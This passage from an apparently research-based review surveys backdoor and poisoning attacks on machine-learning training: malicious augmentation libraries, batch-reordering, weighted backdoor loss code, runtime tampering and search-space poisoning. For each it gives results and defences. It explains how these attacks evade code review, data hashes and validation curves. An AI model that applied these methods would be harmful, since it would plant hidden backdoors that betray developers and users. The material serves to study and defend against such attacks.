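The developer sets α by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a lower backdoor success rate. If a loss of 3 points of accuracy is acceptable to remove 100 points of backdoor success, α is 100/103, or about 0.97. Suppose one candidate has 89% accuracy and 90% backdoor success, a second has 87% and 5%, and a third has 85% and 0%. Their scores are 83.8, 84.3 and 82.5, so the tuner picks the second. The third scores lower than the second because it gives up two more points of accuracy to remove only five more points of backdoor success.

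Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum, weight decay, the choice of optimiser and several ways of adding noise. The number of epochs was not among the settings they varied, so the results say little about stopping time. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of examples:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Resistance point | Gain | Poisoned examples at that point |
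|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4 times | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA, smiling or not | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9 times | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3 times | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5 times | 51 → 128 |
| RTE, pairs of sentences | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9 times | 10 → 39 |

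The abstract reports a gain of 3 to 5 times, which fits every dataset except ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, this only means that an attacker needs 16 images instead of 3, which would make little difference to anyone who can upload files by script.

Realistic backdoors already need more poison, and the new settings raised those amounts too. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger needed about 294 poisoned images instead of 97. Narcissus, one of the attacks in the Meta-Sift tests, needed 33 instead of 9. Across four such attacks, the amount of poison needed rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7, while accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points.

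Accuracy soon drops sharply as resistance increases. On CIFAR-10, a 9.3-fold gain in resistance lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and a 104-fold gain lowered it by 42.4 points. The resistant settings also hurt small classes. They lowered accuracy on cats when the researchers cut that class to 500 images, a tenth of its original size.

The method needs about 500 training runs, roughly five times the 99 in the ordinary search. On CIFAR-10, where a run takes 8 to 10 minutes, they take about three days on one graphics card. But the developer does not have to change the training code or know which attack to expect, and poison already in the data did not affect the measurements.

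The search also showed why ordinary tuning does not produce resistant models by accident. On CIFAR-10, the choice of optimiser accounted for far more of the variation in accuracy than any other setting, but it affected resistance no more than learning rate or batch size did. Momentum had the largest effect on resistance but barely affected accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone has little reason to choose a resistant value.

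### When malicious clients choose their own settings

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that poisoned and clean examples go through the same training run with the same settings. In federated learning, a malicious client runs its own training and can choose different settings. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) studies this case. The server chooses settings for the honest clients and announces them to all clients, so the malicious ones can choose their own settings in response.

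Faster training by honest clients weakened backdoors in these experiments, whereas Wan and colleagues weakened theirs by slowing training down. Faster honest training helps because a federated server averages competing updates. Suppose 10% of clients are malicious and their gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction to the honest ones. Honest clients then contribute 0.9 times their learning rate to the averaged update, and malicious clients contribute 0.1 times theirs in the opposite direction. To cancel the honest contribution, the malicious clients need a learning rate nine times the honest one. That is 0.45 if the honest rate is 0.05, and 1.35 if it is 0.15. Rates that high can make the shared model collapse, which ruins the backdoor as well. In a central run, changing the learning rate speeds up or slows down learning from both clean and poisoned examples, so neither gains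 this advantage.

Lachnit and Karame tested four attacks, mainly on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which 10 were malicious. A3FL adjusts its trigger to anticipate how the shared model will change. Chameleon makes poisoned images resemble the target class in the network's internal features. DarkFed works without any real training data, and FCBA splits the trigger into pieces and trains malicious clients on combinations of them. The table shows how far the highest backdoor accuracy that the attacker could reach fell, in percentage points, when the researchers changed one setting of the honest clients:

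| Change by honest clients | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Local epochs per round from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Irregular |

More local epochs and smaller batches give honest clients more training steps per round, and so more influence on the average. In the FCBA attack, malicious clients enlarge their updates before sending them, and with some batch sizes this made the whole model perform no better than guessing.

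The researchers also measured the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack ends in which the trigger still works more than half the time. Honest training gradually overwrites a backdoor once the malicious clients leave. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights at each step, had little effect on A3FL during the attack, but raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the maximum lifespan by 95.6%.

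They then looked for one group of settings that would work against all four attacks, with and without defences on the server. They arrived at a learning rate of 0.15 that falls slowly, with 10 local epochs and batches of 32. Typical studies use a rate of 0.1, with 2 epochs and batches of 64. In response, a greedy attacker picked the best value for each of its settings separately, while a stronger one searched over all of them together.

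The four server defences compare the clients' updates. Krum keeps the single update closest to its neighbours, Multi-Krum averages several such updates, and Bulyan adds a step that trims extreme values. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. Lachnit and Karame highlight these combinations, chosen for their good trade-offs. The figures after each arrow are for the recommended settings and the stronger attacker:

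| Attack | Server defence | Backdoor accuracy during attack | Lifespan in rounds | Ordinary accuracy during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | FoolsGold | 95.0% → 72.8% | 994 → 8 | 85.4% → 85.5% |
| Chameleon | None | 72.3% → 12.3% | 312 → 0 | 88.9% → 84.7% |
| DarkFed | Bulyan | 11.2% → 11.4% | 0 → 0 | 81.0% → 81.1% |
| FCBA | FoolsGold | 39.4% → 23.5% | 0 → 0 | 82.9% → 85.2% |

Guessing would give about 10% in this test, so the settings almost eliminated Chameleon. DarkFed had already failed against Bulyan with its original settings. A3FL remained dangerous. With no server defence, the recommended settings reduced its backdoor accuracy during the attack by only 10.3 points, although they cut its lifespan by 98.6%. A short lifespan protects users only if the malicious clients leave or the server removes them, because an attacker who stays can keep renewing the backdoor.

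Without an attack, the recommended settings lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 5 points with FoolsGold, Multi-Krum or no defence. The model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247, so Lachnit and Karame say that the settings add little or no computation. But each round involves 10 local epochs instead of 2, so a client taking part in every round would make 1,640 passes through its data instead of 494, which matters if the clients are phones.

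The evidence is also limited to image classification. In an analysis of the single-setting experiments, five settings of the honest clients together accounted for only 16% to 19% of the variation in backdoor accuracy and lifespan. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between attacks and from the malicious clients' own settings.

### What control of the victim's settings would give an attacker

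The same results suggest what an attacker could gain by changing a victim's learning rate or stopping rule. In a centralized training run, changing the settings cannot create a chosen backdoor by itself, because the trigger has to come from poisoned data or code, but it can make a small amount of poison effective. If the developer of Wan and colleagues' model had planned to stop after two epochs, an attacker who changed the limit to ten would have raised the backdoor's success rate from 21.4% to 92.8%. Validation accuracy would also have improved, so a colleague reviewing the change might well have welcomed it.

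Reversing the hyperparameter changes made by Mithridates would look equally harmless. On CIFAR-10, it would cut the number of poisoned images needed for the easy backdoor from 16 to 3 and raise accuracy by 2.8 points. Longer training would also spoil a loss-based filter, as it did when Wan and colleagues measured losses after six epochs.

An attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy might turn off early stopping or make the program keep the last weights instead of the best ones. With the poison that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues studied, this would reduce accuracy from 57.3% to 8.15%. A clean test set would expose the damage at once, so this attack suits someone who only wants to waste the victim's time.

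A data supplier may be able to delay stopping without access to the settings. Suppose the developer in the two-weight example draws the validation set from the same pool, so 1% of it is poisoned. After 50 steps, the ordinary weight is almost perfect, and the loss on clean validation examples is about 0.00001. The loss on the mixed set is about 0.0045, nearly all of it from the poisoned examples, and it keeps falling as the model learns the trigger. A rule that stops when improvements become very small would end training much later with the mixed set than with a clean one.

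In federated learning, an attacker would want the honest clients to use a low learning rate. Lachnit and Karame came closest to testing this directly when they reran the original A3FL experiments. They noticed that the honest clients' learning rate in those experiments fell to 0.002 just as the attack began. When they used a constant rate of 0.02 instead, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, and its accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%. So an attacker who could impose the low rate at the right moment might make the backdoor last almost five times as long. The constant rate also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%, so here too the setting that helped the attacker looked better to the developer.

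The researchers who designed A3FL chose that schedule themselves, and none of these studies tests an attacker who sets the victim's learning rate or stopping rule. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude attacks on the training system, and Lachnit and Karame assume an honest server. The case for such an attack therefore rests on comparisons between settings the researchers chose. An insider who can edit training code also has more direct options, which may be why researchers have given this attack little attention.

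A developer could check for unapproved changes by comparing each run's settings with an approved record. If a change was approved because it raised accuracy, measuring the resistance point again would be more informative. A sharp fall would show that the model had become easier to poison even though its validation score had improved. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed only 27 training runs for their measurements.

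## Backdoors inserted through augmentation, batch order and loss code

An attacker who can edit training code can plant a backdoor without changing the hyperparameters or the stored data. During training, the program makes altered copies of the examples, groups them into batches and computes a loss, and malicious code at any of these steps can insert the backdoor.

### Why checks on stored data miss augmentation code

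Augmentation code makes its randomly altered copies during training, and the program discards each copy after one use. If the road-sign developer runs 100 epochs on 6,000 photographs, the network trains on 600,000 altered copies, none of them saved to disk. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out that saving them would require storing a separate copy of the dataset for every epoch.

Developers who check their data usually do so before this step. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) recommends checking the hashes of the training and validation sets once, before training begins. The hashes will still match if a malicious library alters the images afterwards.

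### Simple transformations as triggers

*Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents three attacks in which someone publishes a working but malicious version of an augmentation library. The simplest takes a random share of the images, applies an ordinary transformation such as a 45-degree rotation, and changes their labels to one target class. The classifier learns to put any rotated image in that class. The attack needs access to the labels, which the library has if it wraps the whole dataset, as is common.

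Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean test images, then the attack success rate, both in percent. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and here the pasted part comes from the target class.

| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25 / 9.84 | 94.43 / 10.08 | 78.13 / 2.33 |
| Vertical flip | 98.76 / 98.51 | 92.46 / 98.73 | 74.97 / 91.94 |
| 45-degree rotation | 99.15 / 99.97 | 94.66 / 100 | 77.45 / 100 |
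| Inverted colours | 99.27 / 100 | 94.05 / 98.96 | 77.54 / 95.91 |
| Gaussian blur | 99.22 / 100 | 94.37 / 100 | 77.45 / 100 |
| CutMix | 98.83 / 80.78 | 94.43 / 99.34 | 77.44 / 99.33 |

No trigger except the vertical flip lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. A developer would probably see normal training and validation curves, because the network learns the transformed images easily and the validation images do not contain the trigger.

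Developers add rotations so that the network will recognise rotated signs, but the backdoored network puts them all in one class. Validation on unaltered images cannot show this failure. The developer could check for it by rotating the validation photographs with separate code and measuring accuracy again. Rance and colleagues did not try this, but with attack success rates near 100%, the failure would be obvious.

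### A generator that adds the trigger

The second attack uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new images. A normal generator for augmentation takes a real image and returns a different image of the same class. When the malicious generator receives an image of the target class, it sometimes returns an image of another class that contains the trigger. The library keeps the original label, so if the target class is 1, the model trains on a handwritten 0 with the trigger, labeled as a 1.

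No line of code changes a label, and a code review would find nothing because the behaviour is in the generator's weights. The attacker has to train the generator on suitable data and get the developer to use it. Rance and colleagues varied how often an image of the target class produced a triggered one. The cells again give clean accuracy and attack success in percent:

| Share of target-class images that produce a triggered image | MNIST | Omniglot, handwritten characters |
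|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25 / 0 | 84.14 / 0 |
| 25% | 75.91 / 38.60 | 53.10 / 73.33 |
| 50% | 83.30 / 99.65 | 29.66 / 53.33 |
| 75% | 60.33 / 85.12 | 26.21 / 100 |

A developer would almost certainly notice drops of 16 to 58 points in validation accuracy. Anyone who tuned the choice of augmentation would reject this generator even without suspecting an attack. Part of the loss may come from the generator itself rather than the attack. The MNIST baseline matches the one in the first table, so it probably comes from a classifier trained without generated images.

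Diffusion models now generate much more realistic images, which makes this route more plausible than it was in 2022. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a diffusion model that still produces what the user asks for but adds a hidden trigger to its images of the target class. Classifiers trained on those images learn the backdoor. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) places the trigger in the compressed representation from which Stable Diffusion builds an image. In both attacks the image matches its label, so the classifier should lose much less accuracy than it did with the 2022 generator.

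### Clean images that imitate a poisoned batch

The third attack changes no labels and produces only images that ordinary augmentation could have produced. It works because a training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Suppose a model has two weights, and a poisoned batch would give the gradient (2, −1). Two clean images with gradients (3, 1) and (1, −3) have the same average, so training on them as one batch changes the weights in the same way.

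Rance and colleagues applied this idea to AugMix, an augmentation method that chains several transformations and blends the results in random proportions. Their version instead trains a substitute model alongside the victim's and adjusts the proportions over 200 steps until the gradient of the clean batch resembles that of a poisoned one. It therefore has to store information between batches, which ordinary augmentation code rarely needs to do.

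A classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs was then fed ten of these batches. With 128 images per batch, the backdoor worked on 95.77% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 79.10%, compared with 83.83% without the attack. With 32 images per batch, the backdoor worked on 84.73%. The substitute model had the same design as the victim's model, which probably helped the attack.

The attack would appear as a sudden drop of four to five points in the validation curve. A developer who keeps the weights with the best validation score would then go back to those from before the attack, accidentally discarding the backdoor. An attacker could strike earlier to give accuracy time to recover, but further clean training might also weaken the backdoor. The search for proportions also slows training noticeably.

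### Why the order of batches matters

The idea of imitating a poisoned gradient comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. They changed which images the model saw and when, without altering the images.

Let gⱼ be the gradient of batch j and Hⱼ its Hessian, both measured at the starting weights w₁, and let η be the learning rate. After one pass through all the batches, the weights are approximately

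w₁ − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ

where the second sum covers every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. The first sum is the same in any order. The second is not, because each batch moves the weights and so changes the gradients of the batches after it. The factor η² means that order matters more at high learning rates.

Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Batch A has the loss (w − 1)²/2 and batch B has (w + 1)²/2, so the best weight for both together is 0. One step on A and then one on B moves the weight to −0.01, while the reverse order moves it to 0.01. The difference is small, but longer runs on each batch can make it larger. After 100 steps on A followed by 100 on B, the weight is almost −1. If the same 200 steps alternate between A and B, the weight never moves more than 0.1 from 0.

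Training code normally shuffles the data to prevent such drift, but few developers check that it does. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports finding about 10,800 files on GitHub that shuffle examples before batching them and 290 that shuffle afterwards. In those 290 files, the same examples stay together in every epoch. These mistakes are accidental, but they suggest that a deliberate change could also go unnoticed.

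### What reordering achieved

The attack code of Shumailov and colleagues sits between the stored data and the training program. During the first epoch it only records the examples and trains a small substitute model. From then on it sorts the data by the substitute's loss, for example from easiest to hardest. It can reorder whole batches or move examples between batches. The table gives test accuracy, with the range over four sorting rules:

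| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples moved between batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

These figures come from the best epoch of each run. When the attack moved examples between batches, the best epoch was the first, before sorting began. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did no better than guessing.

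Reordering whole batches would be harder to recognise. Training accuracy on the two image datasets stayed above 99% while test accuracy fell by 11 to 24 points, which looks like ordinary overfitting. A developer would probably keep looking for a fault in the settings, raising the regularisation strength or choosing a smaller network.

Shumailov and colleagues sorted the data only in epoch 10 of a 100-epoch run, and one sorting rule still left final accuracy about 3 points lower. Batches that each contained a single class did the most damage. In a tuning run, 3 points could easily exceed the gap between the best candidates. An attacker might therefore make the developer reject one candidate's settings by sorting the data only for that candidate, though the paper does not test this.

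To plant a backdoor, the code drew 300 random batches of clean images and picked the one whose gradient was closest to that of a poisoned batch. The model was trained on CIFAR-10 for ten normal epochs and then on ten selected batches. If the attacker could see the victim's model, a flag-like trigger covering 30% of the image worked on 91% of test images with 32 images per batch and on 69% with 128. With only a substitute model, the rate was 49% to 68%. A trigger of white lines worked on only 16% to 34%, compared with about 10% without an attack.

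Clean accuracy stayed at 78% to 83%, about the same as without the attack, so the validation curve would not have revealed the backdoor. But because the code chooses images freely, it may repeat some and omit others instead of only reordering them. A developer who counted how often each image appeared could notice this.

Rance and colleagues report that their AugMix attack improved on the best of these results by 5.2%, which is 4.7 percentage points. The older result varied between target classes with a standard deviation of 13 points, and the two experiments used different networks, so the comparison does not show which attack is stronger.

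In the later *BadSampler* attack (2024), malicious clients in federated learning reorder their own batches without adding any poisoned data. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller intervention, in which the attacker chose only the first 100 of 60,000 MNIST examples. The attack selects examples that push down one layer's weights, so that some of the layer's units always output zero and stop learning. Accuracy after five epochs was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% without the attack.

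That result comes from one run per condition. Choosing the first 20 examples lowered accuracy by 0.54 points and choosing the first 50 lowered it by 0.26, so chance could explain much of the difference. The result does not contradict the 2021 results, where the attacker controlled the order of the whole dataset for at least one epoch. Li and colleagues lowered accuracy much more by adding 200 synthetic examples, which left it at around 86% to 88% in most cases even though the victim shuffled the data.

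It is unclear how far the 2021 attack applies to large language models. The attack needs a first epoch to record the data, but developers often train these models on most of their text only once. An attacker who already had the data could rank it in advance, but these experiments cover only small classifiers.

### A second task in the loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, attacked the code that computes the loss. It first computes the ordinary loss for a batch. It then makes a copy of the batch with the trigger and the attacker's labels, computes the loss on that copy, and returns a weighted sum:

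α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (backdoor loss)

The rest of the program then trains the model on both tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker therefore cannot try several values of α and keep the best.

Instead, the code computes the gradient of each loss and picks the α between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the ordinary loss has gradient (4, 0) and the backdoor loss has gradient (0, 2). With equal weights, the combined gradient is (2, 1), and a small step lowers the ordinary loss four times as much as the backdoor loss. Setting α = 0.2 gives the shortest combination, (0.8, 1.6), and a small step then lowers both losses equally. The task with the larger gradient gets the smaller weight, so neither task dominates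 the update.

| Model | Trigger and effect | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine pixels; the model answers "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, further training | One pixel; the model answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Counter of faces in photographs | One pixel; the model identifies four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
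| Classifier of film reviews | The name "Ed Wood"; the review counts as positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Automatic balancing helped less than one would expect from the argument for it. It was tested on a model that reads two-digit numbers and has two backdoors, one that makes it add the digits and one that makes it multiply them. Fixed equal weights gave 94.5% ordinary accuracy and 93% to 94% backdoor accuracy, while automatic weights gave 96.0% and about 95%. An attacker who uses fixed equal weights might therefore do nearly as well, at least on simple tasks.

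The validation accuracy curve would look normal, since no attack in the table lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The training loss might look abnormal, because the program logs the weighted sum instead of the ordinary loss. The attack code can save time by starting only when the model has nearly finished learning, but the logged loss could then jump and training steps could slow down.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov regard extra time and memory as a weak warning sign, because both depend heavily on hardware and batch size. An attacker can also reduce the overhead, for example by altering only 10% of the batches and half of the examples in each.

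The automated tests in three popular code libraries for training models checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Existing backdoor detectors did not help either. Adding a third term to the loss let the attack evade Neural Cleanse, which also fails when its trusted set is contaminated, and reduced accuracy by 0.9 points.

### Defences that researchers have tested

The best-tested defence repeats parts of the training elsewhere. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who pays a cloud provider to train a model. The customer also sends some stretches of the run to several other providers and compares the resulting models. Honestly trained models differ only through random effects and behave alike, so a backdoored one is noticeably different.

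The comparison measures behaviour on partly masked images, because an attacker can keep the weights close to the honest ones by lowering the learning rate. In 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. It also withstood attackers who knew how it worked. The main statistical test needed about six honest servers, and a very high learning rate made the honest copies too different to compare.

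The extra computation depends on how much of the training run the customer repeats. Jia and colleagues give an example in which a run is divided into 45 stretches. Repeating one stretch on five extra servers adds about 11% to the computation used for training. But if the attacker needs only a single step to insert a backdoor, the customer has just a 1 in 45 chance of checking the stretch that contains it. Repeating 23 stretches raises that chance to about half and takes more than two and a half times as much computation as the original run.

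For the attacks in this section, the copies must also run different code. If all the servers install the same malicious augmentation library, they produce the same backdoor and therefore agree. Jia and colleagues assume that malicious servers do not use identical backdoors. They did not test reordering attacks, but they argue that the resulting updates would still look unusual.

An auditor can also repeat a training run exactly. Normally the repeated run produces different weights, because different graphics cards add numbers in different orders and the rounding errors grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solves this by having the trainer record certain rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. The method produced identical weights on three types of card for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a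 language model with 117 million.

If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, a search through saved fingerprints of the weights finds the step where the two runs diverged. This exposes a trainer who departs from the agreed code and batch order, but not malicious code that both parties accepted. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the second run, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a recent system that took 22 minutes to prove training on one batch of 16 inputs.

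### Checks that remain proposals

Rance and colleagues recommend inspecting both the source code and the output of augmentation libraries. Pinning a library to a reviewed version would keep out a later malicious update, but would not help if the reviewer missed something in the approved version. Reviewers could find the label change in the simple attack and the stored substitute model in the AugMix attack. For a generator, they would also have to check its weights and images.

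Logging the data that reaches the model would cover more cases. The developer saves a random sample of images and labels after the last augmentation step and compares each label with the stored one. If the code changes a tenth of the labels, a sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one changed label. CutMix is harder to check because the normal version also changes labels, and a person would have to look at images made by a generator. The check would miss the AugMix attack because its images and labels are both legitimate.

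Malicious loss code makes its triggered copies after the data loader has finished, so a log of the loader's output would miss them. A log at the model's input would show a second, unexpected batch.

A developer can check batch order by generating it from a known seed and comparing it with the logged identity of each example. This isn't enough for an outside verifier, because a dishonest trainer could search for a seed that produces the order it wants. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) derives the seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a short random number, so changing any example changes the entire order unpredictably.

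Choi and colleagues' new checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. They tested the checks on several kinds of falsified training record but not on reordering, and the statistical test shows only whether the trainer used each example between the right pair of saved checkpoints. An attacker could still rearrange batches within that interval. Choi and colleagues also say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) fixes the order in a similar way within a cryptographic proof, which prevents ordering attacks but not data poisoning. The AugMix attack would also work on randomly ordered batches.

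Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose defending against malicious loss code by publishing a signed record of the operations in a normal training step. The program would compare every step with this record, and the attack's extra pass through the model would show up as a difference. They built a prototype but did not measure how reliably it detects attacks. The defense assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code.

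Recomputing the loss with a few lines of independent code would be simpler. If the ordinary loss is 0.5, the backdoor loss is 3.0 and α is 0.2, the malicious code returns 2.5 and the independent code returns 0.5. Checking 50 random batches would almost certainly catch an attack that alters one batch in ten, as long as the checks continue until training ends.

### Tampering below the training script

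A recent attack operates at a lower level than most of these checks. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty et al., 2026) studies a malicious extension to the runtime, the software that carries out the calculations a training script requests. The extension can read and change the numbers in memory after augmentation. An accomplice puts a specially marked poisoned image in the training data, and the extension greatly increases that image's influence on the weights.

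One poisoned image was enough for an attack success rate above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so dataset audits have almost nothing to find. Without the extension, a simple backdoor worked on only 0.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, even with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Package signing and reproducible builds confirm which software the developer installed, but not what it does to the data, and five malware scanners detected nothing.

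A log or loss check in the training script could miss this attack because the extension acts after the script passes on the data. A second run on a different runtime without the extension should still expose it. In that run, a single poisoned image would have almost no effect, so the two models would behave differently in the kind of comparison Jia and colleagues use.

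## Tampering with the search space

Even if nobody has tampered with the data or code, a tuner can only choose among the options in its search space, Λ. The search space is often a short list in a configuration file, which the developer may have copied from a library or a published paper. An attacker who can edit the file can add bad options, delete good ones or change the range allowed for a setting.

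### Architecture search and shared weights

Neural architecture search automates network design. The developer lists the operations that a layer may perform, such as convolution, which detects local patterns, or pooling, which summarises neighbouring values. A search program then picks an operation for each layer. With six operations and 12 layers, there are about 2.2 billion possible networks, too many to train each one from scratch.

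Many architecture search programs use weight sharing to avoid training every candidate from scratch. They build one large network that contains every operation at every layer, each with its own weights. A candidate is a path through this network. The program trains the weights along one path for a short time, then reuses them for later candidates that include the same operations.

In Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), a controller network proposes candidate architectures and receives their validation accuracy as a reward. ENAS alternates between training the weights the candidates share and training the controller, which gradually proposes better candidates.

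### Adding useless operations

In *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021) attacked Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS) by adding useless operations to the list it chooses from. The attack requires no access to the data or knowledge of the task. They expected the controller to learn to avoid a bad operation that appeared only once, so they added many copies of each.

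With six good operations and 300 bad ones, a random pick is bad 98% of the time, and 79% of random 12-layer networks contain no good operation. (The paper lists five standard operations, but its ratios imply six.) The controller soon stops picking at random, but it treats each copy as a separate option, so it must learn to avoid all 300.

On CIFAR-10, adding 300 copies of a dropout layer that deletes 90% of its input to the search space raised the test error from 25.33% to 82.07%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a mixture of bad operations works better than copies of one, but their figures do not clearly support this. A mixture of 80 operations gave an error of 65.55%, which falls between the 50.61% from 36 copies of dropout and the 73.70% from 120.

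The same researchers later described 50 bad operations for each good one as unreasonable. Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021), in *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, tried to manage with one or fewer. The table gives their test errors, averaged over three runs:

| Added operation | 6 copies | 36 copies | 120 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, which passes its input on unchanged | 30.9% | 41.3% | 52.4% | 68.0% |
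| Transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image | 22.4% | 37.2% | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| Dropout that deletes all input | 37.6% | 51.9% | 71.2% | 84.3% |
| Strong random noise | 46.7% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 85.5% |

With six copies, the search space had one bad operation for each good one. At that ratio, random noise did considerable damage, but the transposed convolutions did none.

The researchers then added only two operations, the dropout layer that deletes everything and a "stretched" convolution. The test error rose to 90.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The stretched convolution combines nine pixels spaced 50 pixels apart, but CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so eight of the nine always fall outside the image.

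Neither operation alone explains this result, since six copies of the dropout layer gave an error of 37.6% and six stretched convolutions gave 42.9%. A numerical failure is one possible cause. Saxena and colleagues chose the dropout layer partly because it might produce invalid numbers. A single update could write them into the shared weights, and every later candidate that used those weights would also fail. Such a failure would be easy to notice in the training log.

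Weight sharing probably makes the attack so damaging. Wu and colleagues attribute the controller's poor choices to it, because training a bad candidate also changes weights that good candidates use. In an ordinary grid search, each candidate trains separately, so useless candidates only waste time. If an attacker added 300 useless settings to the nine in the road-sign grid, a full search would take 34 times as long but still find the best of the nine. A random search limited to 20 trials, however, would have a 55% chance of missing all nine.

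### Poisoning the data used for the search

An attacker can also poison the data that guide the search instead of changing the list. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, tested this on DARTS, a search method that also uses shared weights. DARTS mixes all the possible operations at each connection in proportions that it improves by gradient descent. At the end of the search, it keeps the operations with the largest shares, and the developer trains the resulting network from scratch.

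To find out how much damage was possible, the researchers reversed DARTS so that it searched for the worst network. The network it found had no convolutions in its main building block and reached 93.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.20% for the normal search and an average of 96.88% for networks picked at random from the same search space. With clean training data, a bad choice of architecture therefore lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points in this search space.

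The researchers then designed poison to push DARTS away from convolutions. They changed some of the training images slightly and left the labels correct. The attacker knew every detail of the search method. For comparison, the researchers also tried random noise in the images and random wrong labels. They always trained the final network on clean data, so the table measures only the harm done through the choice of architecture:

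| Change to the search data | 1% of images | 5% of images | 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed poison, built with one model | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Designed poison, built with six models | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The designed poison did no more harm than random noise. Coalson and colleagues suggest that it fitted the weights of the models used to build it and did not carry over to the victim's weights. The clean images also outnumbered it by at least nine to one, and they all pushed the search towards convolutions. Wrong labels make the task itself less certain, so they do not have to push the search in a chosen direction. The researchers suspect that DARTS then prefers connections that skip a layer because these add less error. The worst network found with wrong labels had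 only one convolution in its main block.

An attacker therefore needs no skill or inside knowledge to spoil this kind of search, and careless labelling could have the same effect. The harm is small, though. With 5% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by one point, so the developer wasted the computation spent on the search and ended up with a network slightly worse than one chosen at random. The Meta-Sift study also showed that human inspectors find wrong labels much more easily than altered pixels.

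The designed poison's failure is weaker evidence of safety, because Coalson and colleagues tested one search method and left out some known techniques for strengthening poison that needed too much computation. A real victim would probably also train the final network on the poisoned data, and that training could do more harm than the choice of architecture.

### A backdoor in one sub-network

Some developers deploy the whole shared network, called a supernet. A car's sign detector might switch to a large, accurate sub-network in a storm and a small, fast one in sunshine. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) plant a backdoor that works mainly in one sub-network the attacker chooses. They distinguish this from search space poisoning because the attacker changes neither the list of options nor the way the system chooses among them. The attacker could be an insider who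 alters the training or someone who publishes a trained supernet.

Ordinary backdoor training does not stay in one sub-network, because the sub-networks share weights. On a traffic-sign dataset, the trigger then worked on an average of 99.7% of images across 1,000 random sub-networks, so testing any one of them would have exposed it. VillainNet instead trains the target and a random sub-network together on images with the trigger, and minimises

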